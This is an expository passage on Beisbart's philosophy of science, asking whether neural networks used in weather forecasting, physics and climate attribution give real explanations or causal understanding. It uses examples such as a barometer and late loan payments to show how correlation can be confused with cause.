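Suppose a forecaster uses a network to predict a thunderstorm and the storm arrives. Beisbart asks what else she would need in order to understand, from the network, why it happened. He combines several philosophical accounts of understanding into five conditions:

- She has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out whatever is irrelevant.
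- The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
- She accepts it.
- She can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the air had been drier.
- She has good reasons for accepting it.

Weather is a useful test because networks now predict it very well. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to forecast four quantities, including temperature, across the whole globe. They used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Beisbart reports that later networks have outperformed conventional ones. The argument that such a network provides looks like this:

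1. At noon, temperature, pressure and so on had certain values.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones as the network's function, f, specifies.
3. Therefore, temperature, pressure and so on will have certain values at six o'clock.

The second premise might contain a law of nature or describe a mechanism, but nobody can tell unless someone can describe f in terms of what happens in the air. A conventional simulation contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move in general and so connect the storm with many other things. The network's function, as far as anyone knows, applies only to the weather.

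Another problem is that most of the derivation is irrelevant to why there was a storm at all. The output consists of numbers for places all over the globe. The storm is a pattern in some of those numbers, and many different sets of numbers would contain a storm.

If the forecaster can't state an explanation, she can hardly meet the other conditions. She could still believe that the network contains a correct one, much as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address herself. This belief might be reasonable if the network succeeded in an extremely wide range of cases. Beisbart thinks that present networks are mostly too narrow for this argument and may have picked up only correlations, but he leaves open whether the argument could work one day.

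The forecaster could also change the input to make the air drier and rerun the network. Beisbart replies that any understanding would then belong to the forecaster and the computer together, and that she still wouldn't be reasoning from an explanation. His first point may be too strict, since people use calculators and simulations to reason with theories they understand well. His second point is stronger, because a person can get a correct answer about drier air without learning why drier air matters.

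In 2023, Lemos and colleagues did show that a network contained an explanation. They trained it on observations of how the planets move, then searched for a short formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The network also learned the bodies' masses. But the researchers had designed it so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and they had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Scientists who don't know what kind of explanation to expect can't design a network this way.

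### Finding causes with a model

Scientists can learn more by running a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger did this in 2020 with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, trained on the earth's monthly temperatures and on the factors that add energy to the atmosphere or remove it. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human contribution to those factors. If the model is accurate, this result supports the claim that human activity is one of the causes of the warming.

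Suppose someone trains a network to predict storms from a barometer's reading. It puts the chance of a storm at 70% when the reading falls and 10% when the reading is steady. Replacing a falling reading with a steady one in the input lowers the prediction, so the prediction depends on the reading. But holding the barometer's needle still won't stop a storm. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also accompanies the changes that bring the storm, and the network has no separate input for pressure.

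Beisbart therefore requires that a change in the chosen input not coincide with a change in another cause that the model leaves out. Scientists usually need to know a good deal about the phenomenon already to be sure of this. Climate scientists have that knowledge because they understand how greenhouse gases trap heat. With the random forest alone, they would have identified one cause but not the mechanism behind it.

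Beisbart cites Buijsman on algorithms that look for causes directly. They can identify a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and estimate how strong each effect is. Beisbart insists that people still have to interpret the variables as causes, since the algorithm produces only a structure of numbers. This objection seems weaker than the one about the barometer. People also have to interpret the symbols in Newton's equations, and nobody thinks this stops the equations from explaining orbits. It is harder to show that the arrows in the graph match what would happen in the world.

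The engineer has the same task with the late payments. Reducing the number of late payments in a customer's record raises the network's score, but that doesn't show that paying on time prevents default. Irregular wages might cause both the late payments and the defaults. The bank could send payment reminders to a randomly chosen half of its newer customers and compare the two groups a few years later. If the reminders reduced late payments but not defaults, the late payments would be like the barometer, and an economist would have a reason to look at wages.
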